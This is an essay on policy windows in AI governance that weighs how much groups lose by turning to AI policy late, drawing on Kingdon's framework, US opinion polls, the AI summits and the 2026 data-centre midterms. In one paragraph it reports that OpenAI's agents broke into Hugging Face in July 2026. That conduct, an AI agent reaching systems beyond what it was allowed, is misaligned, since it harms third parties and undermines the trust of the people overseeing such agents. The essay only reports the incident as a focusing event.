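# Closing policy windows and the cost of turning late to AI governance

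## Policy windows and the cost of arriving late

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of reaching a government's agenda or becoming law. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the idea its standard form in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. AI governance consists of the laws, standards and public bodies through which societies control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. In this field, the idea of policy windows supports the claim that people who come to governance late lose a great deal, mainly because the windows have closed by the time they can act.

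Suppose a research institute has spent six years on technical research into how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In June, its state legislature passes a bill on advanced AI models. The institute's staff read the final text, dislike what it leaves out, and move a third of their budget into policy. They hire a lawyer who can draft amendments, get to know the committee staff, and have a good proposal by the following spring. By then the committee is busy with housing, the aide who wrote the bill has taken a job elsewhere, and the members who voted for it think of AI as an issue they dealt with last year. Nobody has a reason to take up the institute's amendment, even though nobody objects to it.

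This shift is a late pivot, a move of people and money from other AI safety work into governance after a policy window has opened or closed. The institute's lead time is the time between its decision to work on policy and the point when it can first influence a decision. In the story, the closed window is the only cause of the institute's failure because the story leaves out other factors. A real institute might have lost in June even with a full team, because an industry group outspent it or its proposal was weak. Or the legislature might return to the law two years later, when the amendment would be ready to consider. Distinguishing these cases requires a more precise definition of a window, and Kingdon's is still the usual starting point.

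### Three streams

In Kingdon's multiple-streams framework, problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and policy changes when somebody joins them. Kingdon based it on a study of health and transport policy in the US federal government, conducted largely through interviews, of which there were 240 according to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016). He rejected the idea that policy is made in sequence, with officials noticing a problem, experts drawing up the options and a leader picking the best one. He drew instead on the "garbage can" model, which Cohen and colleagues devised in 1972 for universities and other complex organisations, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. In that model, problems, ready-made answers and people with decisions to make are mixed together, and the outcome depends a good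 deal on which of them happen to be present at the same time.

The problem stream consists of the conditions people think need action. Governments can attend to only a small share of the conditions that could count as problems, so most go unnoticed most of the time. Some get noticed through indicators, such as a rising count of opioid deaths. Others get noticed through a sudden "focusing event", such as a hurricane or an oil spill. Even a large event may not hold attention for long. Kingdon thought it had to reinforce a worry "already in the back of people's minds" (quoted in Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*).

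In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate proposals for years. Kingdon compared this to a primeval soup. Someone floats an idea, others object, someone cuts its cost, and the modified version circulates again. Kingdon called this process "softening up". An idea that survives it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, would be acceptable to the public, and might plausibly win the support of elected politicians. Many of these ideas began as answers to other problems or as ways to help someone get elected.

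The last factor is politics, which includes the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and above all who holds office. Politicians sometimes change their minds, but often nothing happens until voters replace them. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the US tax law of 2017 as a clear example. Donald Trump had campaigned on tax reform, his party held both chambers of Congress, and the bill passed.

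Policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted, join the streams while a window is open. This is called coupling. They may be elected politicians, lobby-group leaders or officials. Whatever their position, they have a proposal ready before anyone asks for it, then look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon thought their power was limited, and compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who can ride the wave but cannot create it.

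Much of the worry about lateness comes from these streams moving at different speeds. Attention can jump to a new subject within days, but a proposal that specialists and politicians will accept usually takes far longer to develop, so someone who starts drafting once the subject has attention is already behind. Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that somebody has a solution. If so, a burst of interest may fail to open a policy window because nobody was prepared.

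### How windows open and close

Some policy windows open on a schedule, so people can plan for them. Elections bring in new office-holders, budgets come round each year, and programmes authorised for a fixed term need renewal before it ends. Other windows open because of a disaster or scandal, and the best anyone can do is keep a proposal ready. In an example from the Maricopa chapter, Congress responded to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 by giving the federal emergency agency more authority to move supplies before a storm. Previously, the agency had waited for other levels of government to ask.

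Disasters probably get too much attention in discussions of timing because they make better stories. There is little quantitative evidence, but Cairney and Jones describe a 1998 study by Michael Howlett, who examined the framework with Canadian data and found that routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, were far more common than random ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from one study of one parliamentary system. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, a group that misses a window can often tell roughly when the next one will open.

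Kingdon gave five reasons why windows close, and a guide for campaigners, Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, passes on much the same set from a summary of his book:

- The participants feel that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.
- They try to get action, fail, and stop spending effort on it.
- The event that prompted the interest passes from view.
- The people change: a sympathetic minister resigns, a committee gets a new chair.
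- No proposal is ready, or several compete and none wins.

Lateness matters more in some of these closings than in others. When a window shuts because no proposal was ready, lateness is close to being the cause, since a group that had started two years earlier might have supplied the missing text. When a law has passed and its sponsors consider the matter settled, a late group has missed the chance to shape the law and has to argue for reopening it. But when a crisis fades or a minister resigns, the window closes on everybody, including groups that started early. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows for major change close before anyone manages to exploit them. If that is right, we can infer little about what a group lost by being late from the fact that it missed a window. The loss depends on what an early group of the same size and skill would have achieved, which will often be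 nothing.

American gun control is a useful check on how much lateness matters, because its advocates are not late. According to the Maricopa chapter, support for stricter laws can jump by up to 20 per cent after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, long before a bill can get through Congress. Universal background checks have had more than 90 per cent support in polls. The proposals exist and focusing events keep occurring, but Congress has lacked a majority willing to act, and early preparation in the policy stream cannot substitute for one.

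The word "window" also usually sounds more final than the metaphor behind it. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a 2008 article by Steffen Brunner that traces Kingdon's metaphor to the launch window of a space mission. A crew that misses the window waits for the planets to align again. Kingdon wrote that people who fail to use an opportunity "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". On this account, missing a window causes a delay, and how bad that is depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime.

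### Agendas, decisions and the Overton window

People use "the window" to mean either a chance to get officials to pay serious attention to a subject or a chance to get a decision, such as a vote, a signature or a final rule. Kingdon made a similar distinction between the governmental agenda, which is the subjects officials are attending to, and the shorter decision agenda, which is the subjects up for a choice. A problem or a political change can by itself put a subject on the governmental agenda, but to reach the decision agenda, a subject generally needs all three streams, including a worked-out proposal.

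Many subjects reach a government's agenda but never come close to being adopted as policy. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, starts by asking why. Kingdon built his framework to explain the agenda. Later scholars have extended it to decisions, implementation and even the termination of policies. In their versions, a single law may involve one coupling that produces a bill and another that gathers the votes.

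A late group can misjudge its chances if it confuses the agenda window with the decision window. Hearings, headlines and speeches are signs of an agenda window, and they may die down while a bill is still in committee, with months of amendment ahead. A group that takes falling salience (the attention the public, the press or politicians give an issue) as proof that the window has shut may give up too early. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because public attention may still be high weeks after negotiators have settled the text and the decision window has closed.

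A policy window is also different from the Overton window, which is the range of positions a politician can hold without looking extreme. The Overton window is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. A policy can be within that range for decades without being possible to pass. Background checks on gun buyers, for example, have long been an acceptable position but have not become a federal requirement for every sale. The range of acceptable positions also tends to move more slowly than a policy window. In the polls that the Maricopa chapter cites, American support for same-sex marriage was 44 per cent in 2010 and passed 60 per cent roughly five years later. Someone who joined that campaign in its last year could still draw on the whole shift in opinion. When people say that an event such as a famous product launch "opened the window" for AI rules, they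 could mean either kind of window. Latecomers can still benefit if the launch widened the range of acceptable opinion, but they may not if it made legislators only briefly willing to act.

### The trouble with spotting windows

The framework has a reputation for being used loosely, and much of the evidence comes from Cairney and Jones. They read 41 studies, mostly from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the framework's leading scholars, had compiled to illustrate its use. These were meant to be good examples, but only three tested hypotheses. Cairney and Jones also cite a larger review by Michael Jones and colleagues, who judged that 311 of 1,933 publications citing the framework since 2000 had really applied it. Of those 311, 39 stated clear hypotheses, and about a third discussed all five of Kingdon's main concepts. Cairney and Jones attribute this pattern to the framework's intuitive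 appeal and to how easy it is to start using, since a researcher can write a publishable case study after reading one book or a couple of chapters.

Some of the testing that was done went against Kingdon's theory. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in violence prevention in Texas schools and found that the same people took part in both the problem stream and the policy stream, which the theory treats as separate. Zhu's work on China found that a proposal's technical infeasibility could help bring about change, whereas Kingdon would have expected it to make the proposal fail.

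Using the term "window" loosely is particularly harmful because people are then tempted to identify windows after the fact. An analyst working backwards from a law that passed will always find some attention, some proposal and some willing politicians, and can call the combination a window. The same analyst can always explain a bill's failure by saying the window closed. Neither explanation adds anything to the record of what passed and what failed. The problem is worse for late pivots, because "we missed the window" can't be checked and is a more comfortable explanation for a defeat than "our proposal was bad" or "the other side had more votes".

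The remedy is to define the signs of an open window before checking whether policy changed. This is fairly easy for scheduled windows, because the date of an election or a law's expiry is public well in advance. For other windows, an analyst could specify a level of press coverage, a number of hearings, or a pending bill with a sponsor in the majority, and then compare how often policy changed with and without those signs.

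Scholars who work with the framework accept much of the criticism. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that the field needs shared definitions and a common way of working, and they set out to supply both. They gather the hypotheses that researchers have drawn from each part of the framework, along with the studies that tested them, and review the qualitative and quantitative data that can be used to measure the streams, the windows and the work of entrepreneurs. In an updated count, they found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which 334, about one in ten, stated in their abstracts that they applied it. The yearly number of these applications rose from 19 to 59.

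That is a fair answer to the criticism that nobody could test the framework, though a rising number of articles shows popularity rather than rigour. Health, governance and the environment account for about two-thirds of the articles that DeLeo and colleagues counted, while technology is one of sixteen subject areas that share the last 19 per cent. Anyone who applies Kingdon's framework to AI is therefore applying lessons from fields such as health and the environment to an industry that changes much faster.

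### Four premises

With the vocabulary in place, the claim about lateness comes apart into four premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine:

1. Windows are short.
2. Preparation takes longer than a window lasts.
3. A window that has closed seldom reopens.
4. What governments decide while it is open sticks.

The four premises are not enough to support the word "mainly" in the claim. Even if all four are true, a late group could still lose more from having weak contacts or a well-funded opponent than from any missed opening.

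The length of a policy window depends on which window is being timed. Public interest after a shooting lasts weeks. A bill can stay open to amendment for a year or more, and drafting detailed rules under an enacted law may take even longer. A sound test needs start and end dates that do not depend on whether anyone succeeded, and it should time attention and decisions separately. Evidence that attention to AI fades within three months would not show that a legislature becomes less willing to amend a bill over the same period.

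Kingdon's account of softening up supports the claim about preparation, but it has a serious rival in Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, in which long periods of stability give way to sudden and sometimes radical change. As Cairney and Jones explain, Baumgartner and Bryan Jones think an idea may need little softening up if it reaches a venue with no strong commitment to existing policy. A young field with few rules and no old guard might be such a venue, and a newcomer with a rough idea and good timing could do better there than Kingdon would predict. A late group may not need to write its own proposal either, since many of the studies that Cairney and Jones review describe governments importing solutions from other countries or from international bodies. A group willing to back someone else's proposal can shorten its own lead time, though it still has to find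 staff and earn some trust.

The claim is probably most open to challenge on whether windows reopen. Howlett's result and the launch metaphor both suggest that they do, and a country with fifty state legislatures has many places for one to open. But a later window may not suit the original proposal. The annual budget is a regular opening that may have no room for AI, and a second chance to pass some AI law is not necessarily a second chance to pass the one that failed. Reopening was least useful in the gun-control case, where attention kept returning to the same blocked Congress. A fair count would therefore include only later openings in which a proposal close to the original had a realistic prospect of passing, and it would record how long the wait was. If the wait is usually a year or two, missing a window means a year or two of harm that the rule would have prevented. That may be a lot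 of harm if AI capabilities advance quickly in the meantime, but it is a different kind of loss from permanent exclusion.

The last premise concerns entrenchment, the process by which an adopted rule, or a defeat, becomes harder to reverse. Kingdon offers less help here because he was explaining how subjects reach the point of decision, not what happens afterwards. Later studies give some reason to doubt the premise. Cairney and Jones cite several in which a government adopted a policy while the solution was still vague, so that another round of coupling was needed, perhaps at another level of government, to settle what it meant in practice. Where that happens, the first decision leaves a good deal open, and a group that arrives for the second round has missed less than it fears. But if early decisions are easy to undo, the early winners have also gained less than they think, and they will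 have to keep paying for staff to defend what they won.

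## How attention to AI rose after ChatGPT, fell and returned

Voters' worry about AI, journalists' coverage of it and legislators' work on it have changed at different speeds since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People who think that policy windows for AI are short usually cite falling attention. They say that AI safety was a subject for prime ministers in 2023 and that governments had moved on by early 2025. Some attention did fall between those dates, but voters' worry hardly fell at all.

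### What happened to attention on other issues

The best-known account of fading attention is the "issue-attention cycle", which the American economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay on environmental concern. At first, a problem may be bad but receive little public attention. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the country can fix the problem if it tries. People gradually learn what a fix would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some get discouraged, some get bored, and another issue arrives. Interest settles well below its peak, though usually above where it started. Downs thought that agencies and programmes created at the peak would mostly survive, and that a once-prominent issue could regain the public's interest later.

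Downs argued from examples and did not measure how long each stage lasts, so we can't use his cycle to work out when interest in AI should have faded. He also didn't expect every issue to follow the cycle. He thought it likely for problems that hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and became dull once the first drama had passed. AI fits only part of this description. Powerful companies benefit from it, but most Americans expect it to reduce the number of jobs, and new models keep creating drama. By Downs's reasoning, attention to AI might fade more slowly than attention to an oil spill.

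In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that it depended heavily on who was organised to use the event. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. After more than a decade of deadlock over oil-spill law, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months after the spill. Hurricanes have killed far more people, but few organised groups pressed for better prevention, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

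*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of research on focusing events, describes them as sudden, rare and harmful, with effects that differ across policy areas. For one to change policy, officials have to pay attention to the problem it exposes and learn something from it. Few researchers have studied how this happens over time, so there are few measurements of how long it takes. Legislators took seventeen months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, which doesn't conflict with public interest lasting about a month after a mass shooting, because the first figure measures legislative work rather than public attention.

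ChatGPT's release was sudden and showed millions of people what AI could do, but it was not a focusing event in this sense because it did no obvious harm. Research on disasters is therefore only a loose guide to what to expect afterwards.

### Public concern rose once and stayed up

The most useful series on public concern comes from the United States, where researchers have asked adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the results for all adults and by party. The figures for adults under 30 come from Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and, for 2025, from Tynes's news report *Pew*.

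Percentage of US adults who were more concerned than excited (each party includes independents who lean towards it):

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | – |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | 55 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey took place in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and the 2023 survey in early August, so concern rose 14 points in roughly eight months. ChatGPT was probably the main reason, but the survey data can't separate its effect from that of other events that spring, including the release of GPT-4, a much stronger model, and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Concern then stayed within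 two points of its 2023 level for three years, and sampling error alone could produce differences of that size. In 2024 and 2025, when governments were supposedly losing interest, the public was about as worried as in 2023.

Overall concern held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten points among Democrats. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. A campaigner starting in 2026 would therefore have had to look for allies among different people than one starting in 2023.

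Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years of the series. Concern among younger adults kept rising, by eight points in each of the last two years, and passed 50 per cent for the first time in June 2026. Worry about jobs seems to be a large part of the reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

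Public concern about AI persisted as more people used it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which draws on a February survey of 5,119 people, reports that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026. About a quarter of adults now use some chatbot every day. In the same survey, majorities thought that AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk. Regular use may be one reason why AI has not followed Downs's cycle, since it keeps reminding people of the technology, whereas they can go years without thinking about oil tankers.

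However, the yearly question measures whether people are more concerned than excited, not how much they care. Someone can be more concerned than excited for five years without mentioning it to a politician or letting it affect their vote. A yearly survey would also miss alarm that rose and faded between one August and the next. And because the question is about AI in daily life, a worried respondent might be thinking of job losses, fake videos or a chatbot's bad medical advice as easily as the loss of control over advanced systems. The series is good evidence that public worry did not go away, but much weaker evidence that voters were demanding any particular law.

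### Press coverage and bills in Congress

Press attention to AI risk is hard to measure because a search for "AI" in a newspaper archive returns chip-company earnings, phone reviews and arguments about school essays alongside stories about risk and regulation. Business coverage probably grew with investment through 2024 and 2025, so a simple count could rise even if journalists were losing interest in safety. Testing this would require counting stories about risk separately, with the same outlets and search terms throughout. Without such a count, the claim that the press lost interest in AI risk after 2023 is plausible but unproven.

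There is better evidence on what the discussion was about. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) studied how talk of AI risk shifted in EU policy-related documents and media articles. They combined automated text analysis with qualitative content analysis, and organised the study around the spread of general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) after ChatGPT's release and the introduction of the EU AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at scale.

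Most items on that list are not closely related to the warnings about human extinction that drew so much attention in 2023. If European officials mostly encountered AI risk as a matter of hacking, skills and access to computers, a proposal on those subjects was easier to introduce than one about systems escaping human control. The study is less useful for determining what caused the shift, because EU institutions were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and either could have changed the discussion.

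*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) provides the main count for Congress. It analysed 150 AI-related bills from the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) and drew on interviews with members, congressional staff and technology executives. The number of bills shows that plenty of members wanted to be seen working on AI, but it is a poor measure of how close any of them came to passing a law, because introducing a bill takes almost no effort. The paper identified areas where Congress and industry might agree, but it also described the legislative environment as fragmented, and competing proposals are one of the reasons Kingdon gives for windows closing.

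A two-year total also can't show whether members slowed down in the second year. The dates of some prominent events suggest that Congress reacted more slowly than the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, when much of the rise in public concern had probably already happened. Senate leaders held a series of closed forums on AI that autumn. A bipartisan House task force published its report in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release and more than a year after public concern had levelled off. Anyone who joined the debate in early 2024 was late relative to public opinion but still had most of a year to talk to the task force.

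### From the "Safety" summit to the "Action" summit

Attention fell most clearly among national governments. In November 2023, the UK invited ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. South Korea hosted a follow-up in May 2024. France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the US and UK declined to sign the closing statement.

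In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone says the change from Bletchley to Paris perhaps best illustrates how much policymakers' interest has "waxed and waned". The possible causes she lists are changes of government, competing priorities, and a growing sense that countries were in a race over AI.

These causes have different implications for groups that start late. If ministers had grown bored, as in Downs's cycle, fifteen months would roughly measure how long their interest lasts, and a group that needed two years to prepare would have had little hope. But Vance was speaking for an administration that had been in office for about three weeks, and the previous one was still interested in AI safety when it lost the election. This is Kingdon's case of a window that closes because the people change. In Paris, a group that had been preparing since 2020 would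 have had much the same reception from the US delegation as one that had opened its office the month before.

The summits also make the fall in attention look larger than it was, because each host chose the name and the agenda. The French government wanted to attract investment and promote its own AI companies, and would probably have held a different sort of meeting from the British one even in 2023. The UK kept the AI Safety Institute it had created around the time of the Bletchley summit, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in the same month as the Paris summit, to suit the new mood. Downs would have expected a body set up at the peak of attention to survive.

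The decline seen at the summits did not extend to legislatures, at least in 2024. The EU AI Act became law that summer, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, in August. Congress was still working on AI in 2025, but some of its most visible work was an attempt to stop states from regulating it. Counts of legislative activity can therefore mislead, because they include both hearings on whether to block AI laws and hearings on whether to write them, which a safety group would view very differently.

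In 2024 and 2025, some national leaders, above all in Washington, clearly became less willing to treat AI safety as a goal in its own right. This was a serious loss for anyone who wanted an international agreement or a federal law, but it mattered much less to someone drafting a state bill in California. Public concern did not fall over the same period, state and European legislators kept working, and Congress changed direction more than it slowed down. Press interest in AI risk may have dropped, though this is uncertain.

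### What came back in 2026

Whittlestone suggested that interest might rise again after an incident such as "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure". Both occurred in 2026. AI companies released much more capable models, and in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Employees of AI companies called for development to slow down.

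The break-in fits the definition of a focusing event far better than ChatGPT's release did. It was sudden, did real harm and suggested that worse was possible. But it hurt a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of, and it produced technical reports rather than the dead seabirds and ruined fishermen of an oil spill. Calls from employees are warnings from people with inside knowledge, not harm that has already happened. They can change how officials understand a problem, but they give the public little to see.

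The timing also makes it unlikely that the break-in revived public concern. Concern was already at 52 per cent in the 2026 survey in the table, which ran from 22 to 28 June, before the break-in. Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, was already high too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) described a survey of 1,000 adults in August, after the break-in, in which opposition was 65 per cent. The two polls are not comparable enough to show a decline, but they don't suggest a jump either.

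Data centres had become an issue for voters. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours building them, calls them a "practical non-issue" as recently as 2025. Politicians changed their positions almost as fast. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the centre of AI development. In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, as Nazzaro and Frazin describe in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They point out that data centres are among the few tangible signs of AI development. People who are uneasy about AI in general can object to a particular building at a planning meeting, with some hope of winning.

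People who oppose data centres are not necessarily objecting to AI. When the August survey asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters were the ones who opposed a local data centre. Both findings can be true, since someone may dislike AI as well as the noise and water use, but mention the water to a pollster because it is the more concrete complaint.

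The July break-in seems to have mattered more to legislators than to voters. In November, members of both parties in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its members want it to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, assess the causes and inform Congress's response. Democrats and outside groups also signalled that their oversight agenda would include companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and one representative was reworking a federal AI bill to expand incident reporting. This is close to what researchers who study focusing events call learning, because the proposals address the kind of failure that had just occurred. But all of this followed an election that gave Democrats control of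 both chambers, and members might have taken up AI in November anyway. The emphasis on incidents is the only real hint that the break-in had an effect of its own.

### What the exit poll measured

The most quoted evidence that attention had returned comes from the NBC News exit poll of November 2026. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a "crucial" (23 per cent) or "major" (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress. In the same poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

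The poll's sample is reasonably sound. The research firm SSRS ran the poll for NBC, CBS, CNN, the Associated Press and several other news organisations. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, the firm planned about 75,000 interviews by mail invitation, phone, text and online panel from late October, plus about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. Some of the online respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and the firm adjusted for that. The CBS finding that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters comes from the same interviews as the NBC figure, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

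The subject of the question is less certain, because news reports describe it differently. Nazzaro and Frazin use "data centers", while CBS News and Reason use "AI data centers". The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, which relies on the news service Stateline, uses "AI and data centers". Lau and colleagues use the same wording and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy in particular. That conclusion depends heavily on the word "and", because a voter angry about electricity prices could call AI data centres a crucial factor without having any view on how companies should test their models. Since CBS shares the poll and uses the narrower description, it is safer to treat the 56 per cent as a finding about data centres.

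Voters also tend to rate many issues as important when a pollster asks about them one at a time. In the same poll, about nine in ten said that corruption and the cost of living were major factors, according to CBS News (2026), so 56 per cent is middling by comparison. When people have to choose a single issue, few choose AI. Reason cites an October NBC poll in which only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Senior congressional staff had expected something similar. In a spring survey published in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent of them put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living.

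Reason argues that the 3 per cent is more impressive than it looks, because almost nobody would have named data centres in 2024. It also argues that anger about data centres feeds into anger about prices. The first point is fair, but the second makes the attention look less secure, at least for people who care about AI itself. If voters dislike data centres because of their electricity bills, their interest could fade when bills fall or when developers start paying for their own power.

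Voters sided against the industry in all but one or two of 41 local measures on restricting data centres, depending on who was counting. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. These votes are harder to dismiss than survey answers, but they took place where the dispute was already intense enough to reach a ballot, so they can't represent the whole country. They do show that voters acted on their concern when given a specific proposal. Most of those proposals were for bans, pauses or tighter zoning. A group bringing Congress a bill on testing advanced models could point to the same voters, but it would still have to persuade members that those voters wanted its bill too.

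## What must be ready before a window opens

A group that hoped to use the November 2026 election to pass a law on testing advanced models needed to have most of the proposal worked out beforehand. Kingdon wrote that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney (2018) quotes this line in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* and adds that workable proposals for major change take years or decades to develop.

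A lead time of "years or decades" is too vague to help a group decide when to start. Lead time includes drafting a proposal, gathering evidence, hiring staff, finding allies and getting meetings with the people who decide. Some tasks take months, and others can take a decade. A group can do several at once and can sometimes use the results of other people's work.

### Drafting and softening up

A good lawyer can draft a short bill in a few weeks, but finding out who objects to it and what would satisfy them takes much longer. This work, called softening up, often takes years and may never end, according to a passage of Kingdon's book reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. Kingdon also thought that the stock of ideas changed more through recombining old ideas than through adding wholly new ones.

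The rule that Americans must hold health insurance went through this process. Stuart Butler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed it in 1989. Republican senators put it in a bill in 1993, Massachusetts adopted it in 2006, and Congress made it part of the Affordable Care Act in 2010. By then, Democrats had combined a conservative idea with their own goal of covering nearly everyone. The idea was ready for a Senate bill after four years. For much of the next 17, there was no president and Congress that wanted it, so counting all 21 years as preparation overstates the lead time.

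Governments can act very quickly when a proposal is ready. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because officials had been seeking some of its surveillance powers since the mid-1990s. But members of Congress had little time to examine the bill, so the case does not show that ready-made proposals are good.

How much softening up a proposal needs depends on its content. Cairney and Zahariadis note that some proposals take off rapidly, and they describe a study of privatisation in which technical feasibility was less of an issue for British telecoms than for British rail. AI proposals probably differ in the same way. Requiring companies to publish their safety policies is technically simple, but requiring them to prove that a model can't escape human control is much harder because experts don't agree on what would count as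 proof.

Cairney writes that policy entrepreneurs in small countries and regions can sometimes move the streams themselves, like Poseidon, while those in Washington mostly wait for an opportunity. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), the Policy & Politics blog summary of his article, applies the Poseidon comparison to issues with low attention and low budgets. AI regulation in California has had too much attention to fit that description, but a small state copying another state's law might fit it.

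### Evidence, staff, allies and access

Evidence can take a long time to influence policy when an industry has reason to dispute it. In 1981, Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer. Parliament did not vote to ban smoking in enclosed public places in England until 2006. According to Cairney, tobacco-control campaigners learned to add other arguments to the science, such as harm to children, the economic cost of smoking, and a right to clean air that outweighed the right to smoke.

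Cairney explains this by distinguishing uncertainty from ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more research can reduce. Ambiguity exists when people can understand the same problem in several ways, and research does little to settle which way they choose. An official who sees AI mainly as a race with China may have little use for another paper on how models deceive their users. But if a group first persuades that official that unreliable models are a security problem, the official may ask for the paper.

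Hiring is faster, but it still takes up much of a short window. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, needed all of 2024 to hire a team of ten because its budget was small and uncertain. Legislative calendars can then add most of another year. California legislators generally must introduce new bills by a February deadline, so a group that hires its first legislative specialist in April must find a sponsor willing to amend an existing bill or wait about ten months.

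In Washington, people can shorten the wait by attaching their proposals to bills already in progress, as Cairney and Zahariadis point out. The National AI Initiative Act was introduced in the House in March 2020 and became law the following January as part of the annual defence bill. But it mostly coordinated federal research on AI and imposed no safety duties on AI companies. Cairney and Zahariadis also warn that many groups rush to join a major bill once it looks likely to pass, so a newcomer will compete for space with people the committee already knows.

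Allies help partly because they show politicians that a proposal has support. Integration and Implementation Insights (2017), a blog on research methods, says that a coalition's size and composition can both matter for this. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, brought hundreds of organisations behind a demand for a ban. Its work led to a treaty that UN negotiators adopted in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

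Experts could reach decision-makers unusually quickly in 2023. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht says that politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and wanted experts to explain it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, and Leicht credits those meetings with helping to bring about the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit. By 2025, he writes, politicians knew more about AI but overestimated how much they knew. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. Someone who arrived in 2025 therefore needed more time to gain access than someone equally able who had arrived in 2023.

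That harm from being late is separate from missing a vote, and it would remain even if another window opened. But it doesn't affect everyone equally, because a newcomer with no record in the earlier fights may find it easier to talk to politicians who distrust the veterans.

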